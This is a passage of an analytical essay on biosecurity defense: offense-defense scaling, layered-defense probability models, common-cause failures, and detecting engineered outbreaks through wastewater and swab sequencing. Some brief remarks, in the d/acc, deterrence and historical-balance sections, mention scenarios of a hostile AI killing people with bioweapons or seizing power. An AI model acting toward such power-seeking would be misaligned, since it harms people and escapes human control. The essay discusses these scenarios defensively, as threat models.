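Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the same preference to technology in general. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. He argues that society should speed up the technologies that make protection easier than attack, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. He divides these technologies into defenses against large physical threats (such as sturdier infrastructure), defenses against microbes, computer security, and tools that help people judge information.

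Buterin has a political reason for favoring defense that is missing from the four pillars. When attack is easy, people tend to accept a powerful authority to keep them safe, and that authority may itself become a threat. Where defense is easy, smaller communities can remain free; his example is mountainous Switzerland. He therefore prefers protection that many people can own and run, such as air filters, to protection that depends on somebody deciding who is dangerous. This also helps with the coverage problem, because no single office's failure would leave everyone exposed.

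In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin conceded that building defenses might not be enough if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. He discussed legal liability for harm from AI and, as a stronger fallback, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Later that year he replied to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a hostile AI kills most people with biological weapons. He objected that a world with such advanced technology would also have far better air cleaning, testing and medicine than we have today.

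His objection is fair but incomplete, because a technology that exists still has to reach people's homes. Defensive acceleration is a rule for choosing what to build, and it leaves open who will pay to install the technology everywhere. It also requires people to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones in advance, which is easy with an air filter and much harder with a tool for designing proteins.

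### Deterrence by resilience

General defenses may also reduce the number of attacks, because adversaries are less likely to try an attack that looks likely to fail. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, builds a national strategy on this idea. The strategy aims to lower adversaries' confidence that a biological attack will succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage.

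Strategists usually distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which persuades attackers that they can't get through. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think both are increasingly insufficient as AI and cheaper DNA technology give more people access to biological weapons. Resilience could also deter attackers, because an attack that gets through may still achieve little. In practice this is close to denial, and the strategy also keeps a role for punishment, since it calls for better ways to trace an attack to its source.

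General defenses might also deter better than local ones. In the earlier example with ten targets, spreading the budget across the sites left each one worth attacking. Spending the same money on the shared measure would lower the value of attacking each site to 12.5, below the attacker's cost of 30, so a rational attacker would give up instead of looking for a less protected target.

In their Belfer Center plan, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a nationwide monitoring system, a trust fund to pay for it, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. The reserve is modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which US airlines commit planes for military use in a crisis. They also want protective equipment and prototype vaccines for prioritized families of viruses. Snyder-Beattie would call those prioritized families a list,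 though one made up of whole families instead of single germs. The Belfer Center plan overlaps a great deal with Snyder-Beattie's but relies more on preparing medicines in advance.

An August 2026 RAND report also presents public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios. Snyder-Beattie suggests that preparedness might even make biological weapons less attractive to a future AI system trying to take power. These claims are hard to test because deterred attacks leave few records.

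### Attackers who adapt, and attackers who don't care

An attacker who knows about the barriers can try to design around them. General defenses are less exposed to this than vaccines, because changing a germ's genes may defeat a vaccine but doesn't help the germ pass through a filter. However, a pathogen that causes no symptoms for a long time could spread before anyone puts on a respirator, and one that persists in the environment would make the barrier much more expensive. Blocking the respiratory route removes a large class of attacks, but the attacker could still switch to others, such as attacks with chemicals or on the power grid.

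Snyder-Beattie concedes that the plan is not robust to combined attacks. He says Soviet planners intended to use biological weapons after nuclear ones, and people without power or transport can't easily distribute respirators or filter their air. Stocks that people already have at home would still help. He also expects a lot of human error, and admitted in the interview that he had never worn his respirator for a full working week. People wore masks sloppily during the COVID-19 pandemic, but he thinks they may be more careful when infection is likely to kill them. He may be right, but motivated people can still have masks that fit badly and leak.

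Deterrence by resilience works on people who want a result and weigh the likely gain against what they could lose. Someone who values the attempt itself, for revenge, fame or religious reasons, may go ahead even if it will probably fail. Governments don't always weigh gains against losses either. The Soviet Union invested heavily in contagious agents that could have come back to infect its own people, and Snyder-Beattie thinks its weapons program had acquired bureaucratic interests partly separate from strategy. Deterrence is therefore least reliable against some of the people most likely to cause indiscriminate harm. But a filter removes particles whatever the attacker's motive, so it makes sense to justify the spending by the harm it prevents and to count any deterrence as an additional benefit.

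### Who pays between emergencies

The record on upkeep is much less encouraging. The 2009 flu pandemic depleted the protective equipment in the US national stockpile, according to ISEA's *Safety Equipment Industry Applauds Executive Action to Restructure Strategic National Stockpile*. ISEA, the trade association for makers of such equipment, has an interest in larger purchases. But speakers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *PPE/PPT Supply Chain and Standards During COVID-19* (2023) also noted that the stockpile could not meet national demand when COVID-19 arrived. In his interview, Snyder-Beattie blamed expired masks with broken elastic bands, but he later corrected the transcript to say that the main problem was having too few masks.

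The cycle seems to be repeating. In April 2026, Emory University reported in *Emory’s surplus PPE distribution supports global, local and sustainable stewardship* that it was giving away pallets of equipment from the pandemic that was close to its expiry date. Giving it to people who can use it is sensible, but it shrinks the university's reserve. The federal budget proposal for 2026 would have cut $361 million from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop medical countermeasures, according to *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on the future of biosecurity. A BARDA grant helped fund the development of the respirator that Snyder-Beattie showed in his interview.

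Supporters answer partly that reusable respirators can last ten years or more in storage, so a single purchase could outlast several changes of government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that, rather than leaving the duty to one central stockpile, federal agencies and organizations that receive federal preparedness money keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose multiyear funding for monitoring, with extra money released automatically in an emergency so that officials don't have to wait for Congress to vote.

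Durable equipment can withstand neglect for longer, but someone still has to maintain delivery plans and eventually replace the stock. Waterworks have survived because people drink the water every day and complain when the supply fails. General defenses that reduce ordinary illness, such as cleaner indoor air, could win similar support, while voters see no benefit from a warehouse of respirators until they need them. Swett and Patel report that air filtration, germ-killing light and better respirators currently have no dedicated place in the federal government's advanced research and development portfolio.

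## The case that scale and layering decide the outcome

Some researchers think the outcome depends on how much both sides invest and on how many independent defenses an attacker has to get past. They doubt that either side has a lasting advantage. If they are right, a field that favors offense today could favor defense later without any new invention.

### How the balance changes with spending

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument about investment in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They describe a conflict with a contest success function, a formula that economists use to relate what two rivals invest to how their contest turns out. If A is the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S the success of the attack, then the expected success is

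E[S] = F(A, D)

Investment can mean money, troops or hours of work. Success can be a yes or no, or a quantity such as the amount of land captured.

Strategists have often reduced the balance between offense and defense to a single ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, they call the balance 3:1. This implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, but Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this need not be true. A wall along half a border is easy to walk around, so a wall twice as long is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

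Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a model of a ground invasion. The front has ten points, each of which can usefully hold only a limited number of troops, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker packs a few points as full as possible. If the armies are equal in size, the force that breaks through is largest when each army has enough troops to fill two or three points. Once each has enough to fill five, no attackers get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, because growing investment first helps the attacker exploit gaps and later helps the defender close them.

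### The software model

They find the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a system has N flaws, each side finds flaws at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker then ends up with an expected number of usable flaws equal to

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

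The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The table gives the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort. The last column, which is not part of the model, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
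| 10 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

In the middle column, the defender's position improves steadily once both sides have found half the flaws. But an attacker who needs only one flaw is barely affected until the defender has found the last one. The model is therefore encouraging mainly for defenders who can tolerate a few successful attacks or have other defenses behind the first. It is also more encouraging for defenders who outspend their attackers. For example, a defender who has found 99 flaws faces only a 10% risk from an attacker who has found ten.

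Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the two sides find flaws independently. If both tend to find the same easy flaws first, the defender does better, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools could have this effect. The second is that no new flaws appear. In practice, programmers keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than they are added.

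The pattern also requires defenders to spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with outdated computer security, points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. The pattern therefore doesn't help a hospital that can't afford to look for security flaws.

### Which attacks resemble the model

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. An attack on a fully defended point must fail. The defender must be able to defend every point fully if it spends enough. At lower spending, there must be gaps worth exploiting. The attack must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and fail overall if it fails at every point.

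Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If A missiles attack a ship that fires D interceptors, each interceptor hits with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, then the expected number of hits on the ship is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). With two interceptors per missile, P at 80% and Q at 100%, 4% of the missiles hit the ship, which is four hits from 100 missiles and 40 from 1,000. Growth on both sides at this ratio therefore favors the attacker at every scale. The defender could prevent this only by filling the air around the ship with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drones that hover and coordinate might manage it, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider that far from certain.

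They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions are easy to apply to such attacks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA closely resembles the software model. The number of suppliers is finite, a supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops it, and an attacker will look for one that doesn't check. Screening therefore achieves little if only half the suppliers do it, but could achieve a great deal if all of them do, at least until attackers can make the DNA themselves.

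Developing a medicine for each pathogen fits the model much less well, because the list of threats can keep growing and the defender never finishes covering it. Crowded places open to chemical attack are also too numerous to protect one by one. A power grid has a finite number of substations, but guarding all of them would be very expensive.

Contagion changes the fourth condition in the defender's favor. An outbreak shrinks once R falls below 1, so a defense against contagion, unlike a wall, can work with partial coverage if that coverage holds wherever the disease is spreading.

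Defenders can also share what they learn. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) shows the effect of this with a contest model of computer security, in which the defender has many "attack surfaces", or places where an attacker can get in. If warning signs on one surface don't help detect attacks on the others, adding surfaces dilutes the defense until it has almost no effect on any of them. If every warning fully informs the defense on every surface, the number of surfaces no longer affects how well a dollar of defense works compared with a dollar of offense.

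Suppose, using invented numbers in Bono's formula, that an undefended surface has a 50% chance of a breach, and that putting the defender's whole effort into that surface lowers this to 9%. If the defender spreads the same effort over ten surfaces without any sharing, the chance falls only to about 34% on each, and over 100 surfaces to 48%. With full sharing, it stays at 9% on each surface. An attacker who makes independent attempts on all ten would still have a 61% chance of breaching at least one, so sharing prevents the defender's effort from being diluted but doesn't remove the attacker's advantage from repeated attempts.

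Bono also argues, outside the formal model, that organizations will tend to share too little. Everyone benefits from shared warnings, whether or not they contribute, while spending on private defense partly diverts the attacker to someone else. This is a good argument for publicly funding disease monitoring. A city that finds a new pathogen by sequencing its wastewater warns every other city, but pays for the sequencing itself.

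### Why a few more layers can offset many more attempts

The software model counts flaws in a single line of defense. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University models defense in depth, in which an attack must pass every one of several defenses in sequence. He introduced the basic formula while at RAND in *Defense in Depth* (2019), which he presented as a simple theory for choosing the number and strength of defenses. His 2026 paper applies the formula to very large numbers of intelligent attackers.

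Suppose each layer fails to stop an attempt with probability p. If there are n layers and they fail independently, the every-step formula gives an attempt a chance of p^n of passing them all. Putting that chance into the one-success formula for N independent attempts gives the chance of at least one breach:

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When the risk is small, L is close to N × p^n. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the risk by ten, and each added layer multiplies it by p. If p is 10%, one added layer cancels a tenfold increase in attempts, and six cancel a millionfold increase. To keep the risk constant, the attacker has to increase the number of attempts exponentially with the number of layers.

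Many weak layers can together make a strong defense. In Lohn's example, each layer fails 43% of the time, but ten of them keep the chance of a breach by five attackers to about 0.1%. By the same formula, it would take about 25 such layers to keep the chance of a breach at 0.1% against a million attempts, and about 41 against a trillion. A defender with only ten layers could match that against a million attempts if each layer failed no more than about 13% of the time.

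The exponent can also work against the defender. If attackers become more skilled and p rises from 10% to 20% at each of ten layers, an attempt becomes 1,024 times as likely to succeed. A rise in attackers' skill is therefore much more dangerous than a similar rise in their numbers.

Layers are also more of a burden than the formula suggests. Lohn notes that each one may slow down work or annoy users, which limits how many an organization can have. Outside computing, local layers bring back the cost of covering many targets. A utility with 1,000 sites that wants five layers at each has to pay for 5,000 layers.

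### Delay

Some defenses are useful even if every attacker eventually gets past them. They buy time for the defender to notice the attacker and respond. In Lohn's delay model, the defender detects an attacker at a constant rate λ, and each layer takes time τ to overcome. The chance of getting past one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ), and for n layers it is e^(−λτn). Putting this in place of p^n gives

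L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

The product λτ compares the speed of detection with the speed of attack. When it is 1, the average time to detect an attacker equals the time needed to overcome a layer, and about 21 layers hold the chance of a breach across a million attempts to 0.1%. If detection is half as fast, the defender needs about 41 layers, and a breach is nearly certain with only 21.

If attack and detection speed up by the same factor, the odds for a single attempt don't change, but attackers can fit more attempts into a year. Defenders can compensate by adding layers, about 14 for a millionfold speedup when λτ is 1. They can also slow things down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

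This optimism depends on the defender expelling attackers one at a time. The 2019 paper also models attackers continually breaking layers while the defender repairs them. In that version, the number of layers must exceed the number of attackers multiplied by the repair time and divided by the time it takes to break a layer. If an attacker needs two days to break a layer and the defender needs one day to find and fix it, one layer is enough against a single attacker, but the defender needs more than 50 layers against 100 attackers. Lohn compares this approach to "whack-a-mole" and advises against it for anyone who faces many threats.

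### Attackers who learn

So far a failed attempt has taught the attacker nothing. In Lohn's most demanding model, an attacker keeps trying one layer until it breaks, and the layer then stays broken for that attacker. On average this takes (1 − p)/p failures per layer, or n(1 − p)/p in total. If each attempt escapes detection with probability u, and N_A separate attackers try, Lohn puts the chance of at least one undetected breach at

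L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^(N_A)

In Lohn's main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defense, so breaking one takes 20 attempts on average. Each attempt also has a 5% chance of being detected. An attacker fails an average of 19 times per defense, or 285 times in all, so the chance of never being detected is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 4.4%. Doubling the number of attackers raises that chance to about 9%. Lohn calculates that doubling the number of defenses, the attempts needed to break each one, or the detection rate would reduce it to roughly one in 100 million.

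These figures are too optimistic because the formula treats every attacker as having average luck, and with 100,000 attackers, the defender has to stop even the luckiest. If each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, then an attacker gets past any one layer unnoticed about 51% of the time. About one attacker in 22,000 would get past all 15 layers, which makes at least one breach about 99% likely. The defender needs 22 layers to bring the risk of a breach below 5%. Lohn's main conclusion still holds, because adding seven layers is enough.

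The model favors the defender in assuming that attackers don't tell one another which defenses they have broken, and that the defender repairs everything after detecting an attack. It favors attackers in ignoring that fixing a flaw for one attacker fixes it for all of them. The outcome also depends heavily on how fast attackers learn. If a layer holds only against an attacker's first attempt and always falls to the second, an attacker needs just 30 attempts to get through 15 layers and, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt, does so unnoticed about one time in five.

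The learning model describes the work before a biological release better than it describes the release itself. During that work, each failed attempt can expose the group. Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, the defender can't reset the defenses by expelling the attacker.

### One cause that defeats every layer

All these results require layers to fail for separate reasons. As an illustration, suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of coinciding with something that defeats every layer at once, such as a power failure or a corrupt official with all the keys. If this chance is c, the formula becomes

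L = 1 − [(1 − c)(1 − p^n)]^N

The table gives the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 attempts when each layer fails 10% of the time.

| Layers | Fully independent layers | With a 0.1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 4 | 10% | 67% |
| 5 | 1% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 63% |
| Any larger number | approaches 0% | 63% |

The risk over 1,000 attempts can't fall below 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, however many layers there are. After the fourth or fifth layer, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so money spent on another layer of the same kind is mostly wasted. To lower the minimum risk to 5%, the defender has to reduce common-cause failures to about one in 20,000 attempts.

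The illustration assumes that the common cause arises anew with each attempt. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that a permanent flaw runs through the whole system, which attackers could exploit repeatedly. The chance of a breach from this cause then stays at 0.1% however many attempts they make. A defender should therefore ask whether a shared weakness is permanent or comes and goes.

Lohn's 2019 model assumes a milder form of dependence. Each additional layer is f times as likely to fail if the others have failed, so the chance of passing all n layers is f^(n−1) × p^n, where p is the chance of passing one layer alone. If p is 10% and f is 3, the chance of passing ten layers is about 20,000 times higher than with independent layers, but each new layer still cuts the risk by 70%. As long as f × p stays below 1, adding layers keeps lowering the risk toward zero. Lohn also finds that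 similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among defenses hurts, and he expects attackers to have a lot in common because hackers form close communities. This is more reassuring about many attackers who imitate each other than about one group that has found what makes the layers fail together.

Nuclear power plants supply the best measurements of common-cause failures, because US regulators have collected data on these failures for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists them among the significant reasons why safety systems are unavailable. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, in pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failures to start involve both pumps. For failures caused by the environment, such as debris or extreme temperatures,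 the share is about 3.5%.

If a pump fails to start once in 1,000 tries, two independent pumps would both fail once in a million. If even 1% of those failures disable both pumps at once, both fail roughly once in 100,000 tries, or about ten times as often.

Ma and colleagues also report that common-cause failures at US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Complete failures, the most severe kind, fell from five a year to one every two years. Shared weaknesses therefore do not have to be permanent. But these failures were accidental, and a common cause that turns up by accident once in 1,000 attempts may turn up every time if an attacker knows about it and waits for it.

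### Making the layers different

The obvious remedy is to build layers that have little in common. Continuing the illustration, suppose the defender splits the layers into two groups, each with its own 0.1% common cause of failure. If the two causes are unrelated, both occur in the same attempt only once in a million, and the floor over 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 0.1%. If one such cause in ten still affects both groups, these shared failures keep the floor at about 10%.

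Experience with software suggests that defensive layers often share more weaknesses than their designers expect. Engineers have tried to make programs reliable by having programmers write several versions separately and using the majority output. This works as intended only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and found that programs written independently often contained similar errors. Course notes from the University of Washington conclude that extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one, and Lohn's formula depends on multiplication.

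Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent when the tolerable failure rate is extremely low. A defender who claims a one-in-a-billion chance of failure has usually relied on that assumption to multiply several larger probabilities.

Adding people can also create common causes of failure. After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire, partly because each new guard might be working with the terrorists. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that risk but argued that a larger force can also make a single traitor less dangerous, because it has enough people to ensure that nobody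 is alone with something critical, a rule that already applies to handling nuclear weapons. Bunn's argument is persuasive where managers enforce the rule, but without it extra guards may only add potential traitors.

For biological attacks, late detection is the most likely common cause of failure across defensive layers. Respirators, isolation and emergency vaccines work in different ways, but a late alarm delays all three. Air filters that run all the time don't depend on the alarm, so one such layer may add more protection than several further emergency measures. Because filters need electricity and respirators don't, it makes sense to have both.

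### What history can settle

If scale and layering decide the outcome, new technology may help both sides and leave the balance roughly where it was. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that this has happened. Deaths in war per person varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords to airstrikes. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, but hackers have not taken over the world. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable increase in biological attacks.

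Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it captures, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that favors attack or defense gives neither side a lasting lead. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to be different.

Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replied that conflict deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance. When defense is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. The average also hides brief periods when one state has the upper hand, which can be long enough for it to permanently destroy another. O'Keefe's main concern was an AI system that seizes power during such a period, but the point applies equally to a pandemic that spreads before any vaccine exists.

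O'Keefe also noted that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no war in the data killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but several did in each century afterward. One reader suggested that this might only mean that wars now involve more of the planet at once, which O'Keefe agreed was a good point. For a heavy-tailed risk, growth in the largest events would still matter more than a flat average, whatever caused it.

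Tabarrok's explanation works poorly for people who want only to destroy. Wei Dai replied to him that someone who wants to end the world with a pathogen has nothing to defend. Another commenter, gwern, noted that nobody has built the most destructive nuclear weapons that scientists consider feasible, such as multi-gigaton bombs, but that this doesn't show they are impossible. Only a few governments have ever been able to consider building them, so their absence is weak evidence that nobody ever will. Likewise, if few people have had the skill to carry out a severe biological attack, the absence of one is weak evidence that nobody ever will. The historical record is evidence against the idea that cheaper technology quickly produces more attacks, but we can't infer much from it about how bad the first successful one would be.

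The question is also too broad. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance instead of "the" balance, because each balance depends on the attacker's goal, the form of conflict and the people involved. A country may be able to keep out an army but not a virus, and the threat of retaliation may deter a state but not a cult. Averaging across such cases would obscure differences that a defender needs to know about.

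A measure can improve one balance and worsen another. A government that secretly vaccinates its own population against a pathogen is safer if someone else releases it, but also has less to lose from releasing it. Whether the vaccine counts as defensive therefore depends on who else can get it.

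## Whether a biological release can be detected in time

For a contagious pathogen, the time that an alarm leaves for emergency measures depends on how many people have already caught it and how fast it is spreading. If infections double every T days and a share x of the population has caught the pathogen, the time before it reaches everyone is about

T × log₂(1/x)

If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when 0.1% of the population is infected leaves about ten doublings, or 30 days, before nearly everyone would be infected. The table gives the days left in other cases.

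| Share infected at detection | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 1.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 66 | 40 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 30 | 16 |
| 1% | 33 | 20 | 11 |
| 10% | 17 | 10 | 5 |

The formula implies that half the population is infected one doubling before everyone is. It slightly overestimates how fast the infection spreads in the final days, because real outbreaks slow down as fewer people are left to infect.

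The four-pillar plan aims to detect any new pathogen at least a month before most people in the world would have caught it. If infections double every three days, that means detecting it by the time about 0.1% of people have been infected, which is 340,000 people in the United States. A monitoring system can therefore miss many early cases and still be useful, as long as the rest of the response is ready.

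Laboratory delays reduce this margin. If a week passes between taking a sample and raising the alarm, infections grow fivefold at a three-day doubling time and about twentyfold at 1.6 days. To raise the alarm when 0.1% of people are infected, the system would have to detect the pathogen in samples taken when only 0.02% or 0.005% were infected, respectively.

### What each method can see

Hospital reporting is the oldest method. Doctors notice patients with strange symptoms, or health officials notice unusually many patients with ordinary ones. This works for any disease that makes people visibly ill, but only once they are ill. HIV went unnoticed from 1959 or earlier until 1981 for this reason, according to *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025). Mild early symptoms may not help much, because doctors can mistake them for a cold.

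Hospitals can also test patients with PCR, a technique that copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares PCR to searching a document for a particular word. One common hospital panel tests for 22 respiratory pathogens, and Patel and colleagues expect it to miss most new pathogens unless they closely resemble those on the list.

Air samplers draw air through a filter, which a laboratory then tests, usually by PCR. They can reveal a release within a day or two, before anyone falls ill. This early warning is most useful against agents that don't spread from person to person, because everyone at risk was exposed at the start and may still benefit from early treatment. Samplers miss agents the laboratory doesn't test for and clouds that don't reach them. They are of little use against a disease that arrives with an infected traveler.

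Metagenomic sequencing can detect pathogens that no one chose to test for in advance. A machine reads millions or billions of short genetic fragments from a sample, and software searches these reads for known pathogens, signs of engineering, or unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. One wastewater sample covers a whole city, but hardly any of its genetic material comes from the pathogen. Nasal swabs contain far more pathogen material, but someone has to collect them from thousands of people. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* finds that costs therefore rise more steeply with scale for programs that sample individuals than for those that sample wastewater.

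Laboratories usually sequence swabs with long-read machines, which can recover nearly complete genomes. In tests described in the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), long-read sequencing cost about $300 per billion letters of genetic code, compared with about $3 for short-read sequencing. Swabs and wastewater are both unreliable for detecting diseases that spread mainly through blood or sex, so a complete system would also need other samples.

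A RAND model suggests that environmental sampling is usually the fastest way to detect an outbreak. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two systems that begin sequencing only after a warning, either from patients' symptoms or from wearable sensors. In a simulated outbreak of a virus like the original COVID-19 strain in a deployed military population, environmental sampling detected the virus first, followed by the wearables. Both lost some of their lead over symptom reporting when the disease spread very easily, became infectious quickly or made most people ill. Sequencing environmental samples is therefore most valuable for pathogens that spread unnoticed, and much less so for an outbreak that fills hospitals within days.

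### A pandemic without symptoms

Patel and colleagues at RAND examined an extreme version of the quiet case, which they call the "silent" scenario. An airborne pathogen spreads across the United States, and nobody shows symptoms for months or years. Infections double every 1.6 days, about as fast as COVID-19 appeared to spread in China after the government dropped its restrictions in December 2022. At that rate, one infection grows to more than half the population by day 44. The researchers chose the speed to leave a margin of safety, and they are unsure whether such a pathogen is biologically possible.

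The goal was an alarm at least a week before half the population was infected. At this speed, infections double 4.4 times in a week, so the alarm has to come by the time 2.4% are infected. Rounding down gives a threshold of 1%, which the pathogen would reach around day 35, about nine days before half the population is infected.

To work out how much sequencing this takes, they assumed that software needs to see the same 100-letter piece of the pathogen's genome 100 times in one day. The expected number of sightings is

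I × 2^(−τ/T) × a × n × (l − k + 1)/g

Here I is the share of people infected on the day of the alarm, τ is the number of days between sample and result, a is the share of reads that would come from the pathogen if everyone sampled were infected, and n is the number of reads a day. The last term is the chance that a read from the pathogen includes the piece in question, where l is the length of a read, k is the length of the piece, and g is the length of the genome, set at 30,000 letters.

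They applied the formula to wastewater from airplanes at ten international airports and to swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day.

| | Airplane wastewater | Nasal swabs |
|---|---|---|
| Days from sample to result | 2 | 1 |
| Reads from the pathogen if everyone were infected | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average read length | 180 letters | 1,000 letters |
| Reads a day, from the formula | 90 billion | 515 million |
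| Reads a day, in the summary's recommendation | 145 billion | 16 million |
| Estimated cost per year | $131 million | $129 million |

The last two rows don't match. In their summary, Patel and colleagues recommend 145 billion short reads and 16 million long reads a day, but their cost estimates match the formula's figures of 90 billion and 515 million. The difference hardly matters for wastewater, where the recommendation is the more cautious figure, but it matters a great deal for swabs. With 16 million reads, the formula gives about three sightings when 1% of the population is infected, instead of 100. The system would reach 100 only when about a third of the population was infected, roughly a day before half were. Anyone planning a swab system should probably start from 515 million reads a day.

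The estimates also assume that the pathogen is as easy to find as the COVID-19 virus, which appears to be more plentiful in wastewater than other respiratory viruses. If a pathogen were ten times scarcer in wastewater than the COVID-19 virus, the same system would find it about five days later, and that delay would use up more than half of the nine-day margin.

### What programs can do in 2026

SecureBio Detection, which began as an MIT project called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, comes closest to a working version of this system. It runs a wastewater network called CASPER with its partners. In November 2025, it reported 31 sampling sites in 19 cities and 400 to 800 nasal swabs a week (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2025).

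The RAND proposal calls for 70,000 swabs a week, about a hundred times as many. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes weekly wastewater collection, with about a billion pairs of reads per sample. If every site sent one sample a week, the network would produce about 31 billion pairs a week, roughly 3% of the trillion reads that RAND recommends. By March 2026, the network had released 1.3 trillion reads in all (SecureBio, 2026), which RAND's system would produce in nine days.

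The existing network is also slower than the two days from sample to warning that RAND assumes for wastewater. Its record, set in March 2026, is seven days. At a 1.6-day doubling time, infections grow about ninefold in the five extra days, so the network would need about nine times as many reads to warn equally early. SecureBio thinks the time could fall to five days and, with heavy investment, eventually to three. Faster processing may well be a cheaper way to gain time than more sequencing.

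Even so, the network once found a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, and it had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. SecureBio cautions that these detections don't establish how sensitive the network is, because nobody has counted the cases it missed. Measles is also a known virus, which software can recognize from very few reads, while an unknown virus has to appear many times before it stands out.

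Government networks are further behind on metagenomic sequencing, which doesn't require a list of pathogens to look for. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) monitors wastewater and arriving travelers nationally, but no US government program uses metagenomic sequencing at scale, according to rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*. The paper proposes starting with 10% to 20% of the samples that the CDC already collects. The administration has asked Congress to fund Biothreat Radar, a system that would return results within 24 hours.

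In January 2025, the United Kingdom announced a program to rapidly sequence samples from hospital patients with suspected severe respiratory infections. Patel and colleagues think it could become the best example of large-scale detection without a list. But the program samples people who are already seriously ill, so in the silent scenario it would be of little use until the pathogen started to cause symptoms.

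### Two decades of BioWatch

BioWatch, a US network of air samplers, has the longest record of deployment. President George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had it running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days. The main review is *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. By 2015 the network had about 600 collectors, mostly outdoors, in more than 30 areas, and cost about $87 million a year.

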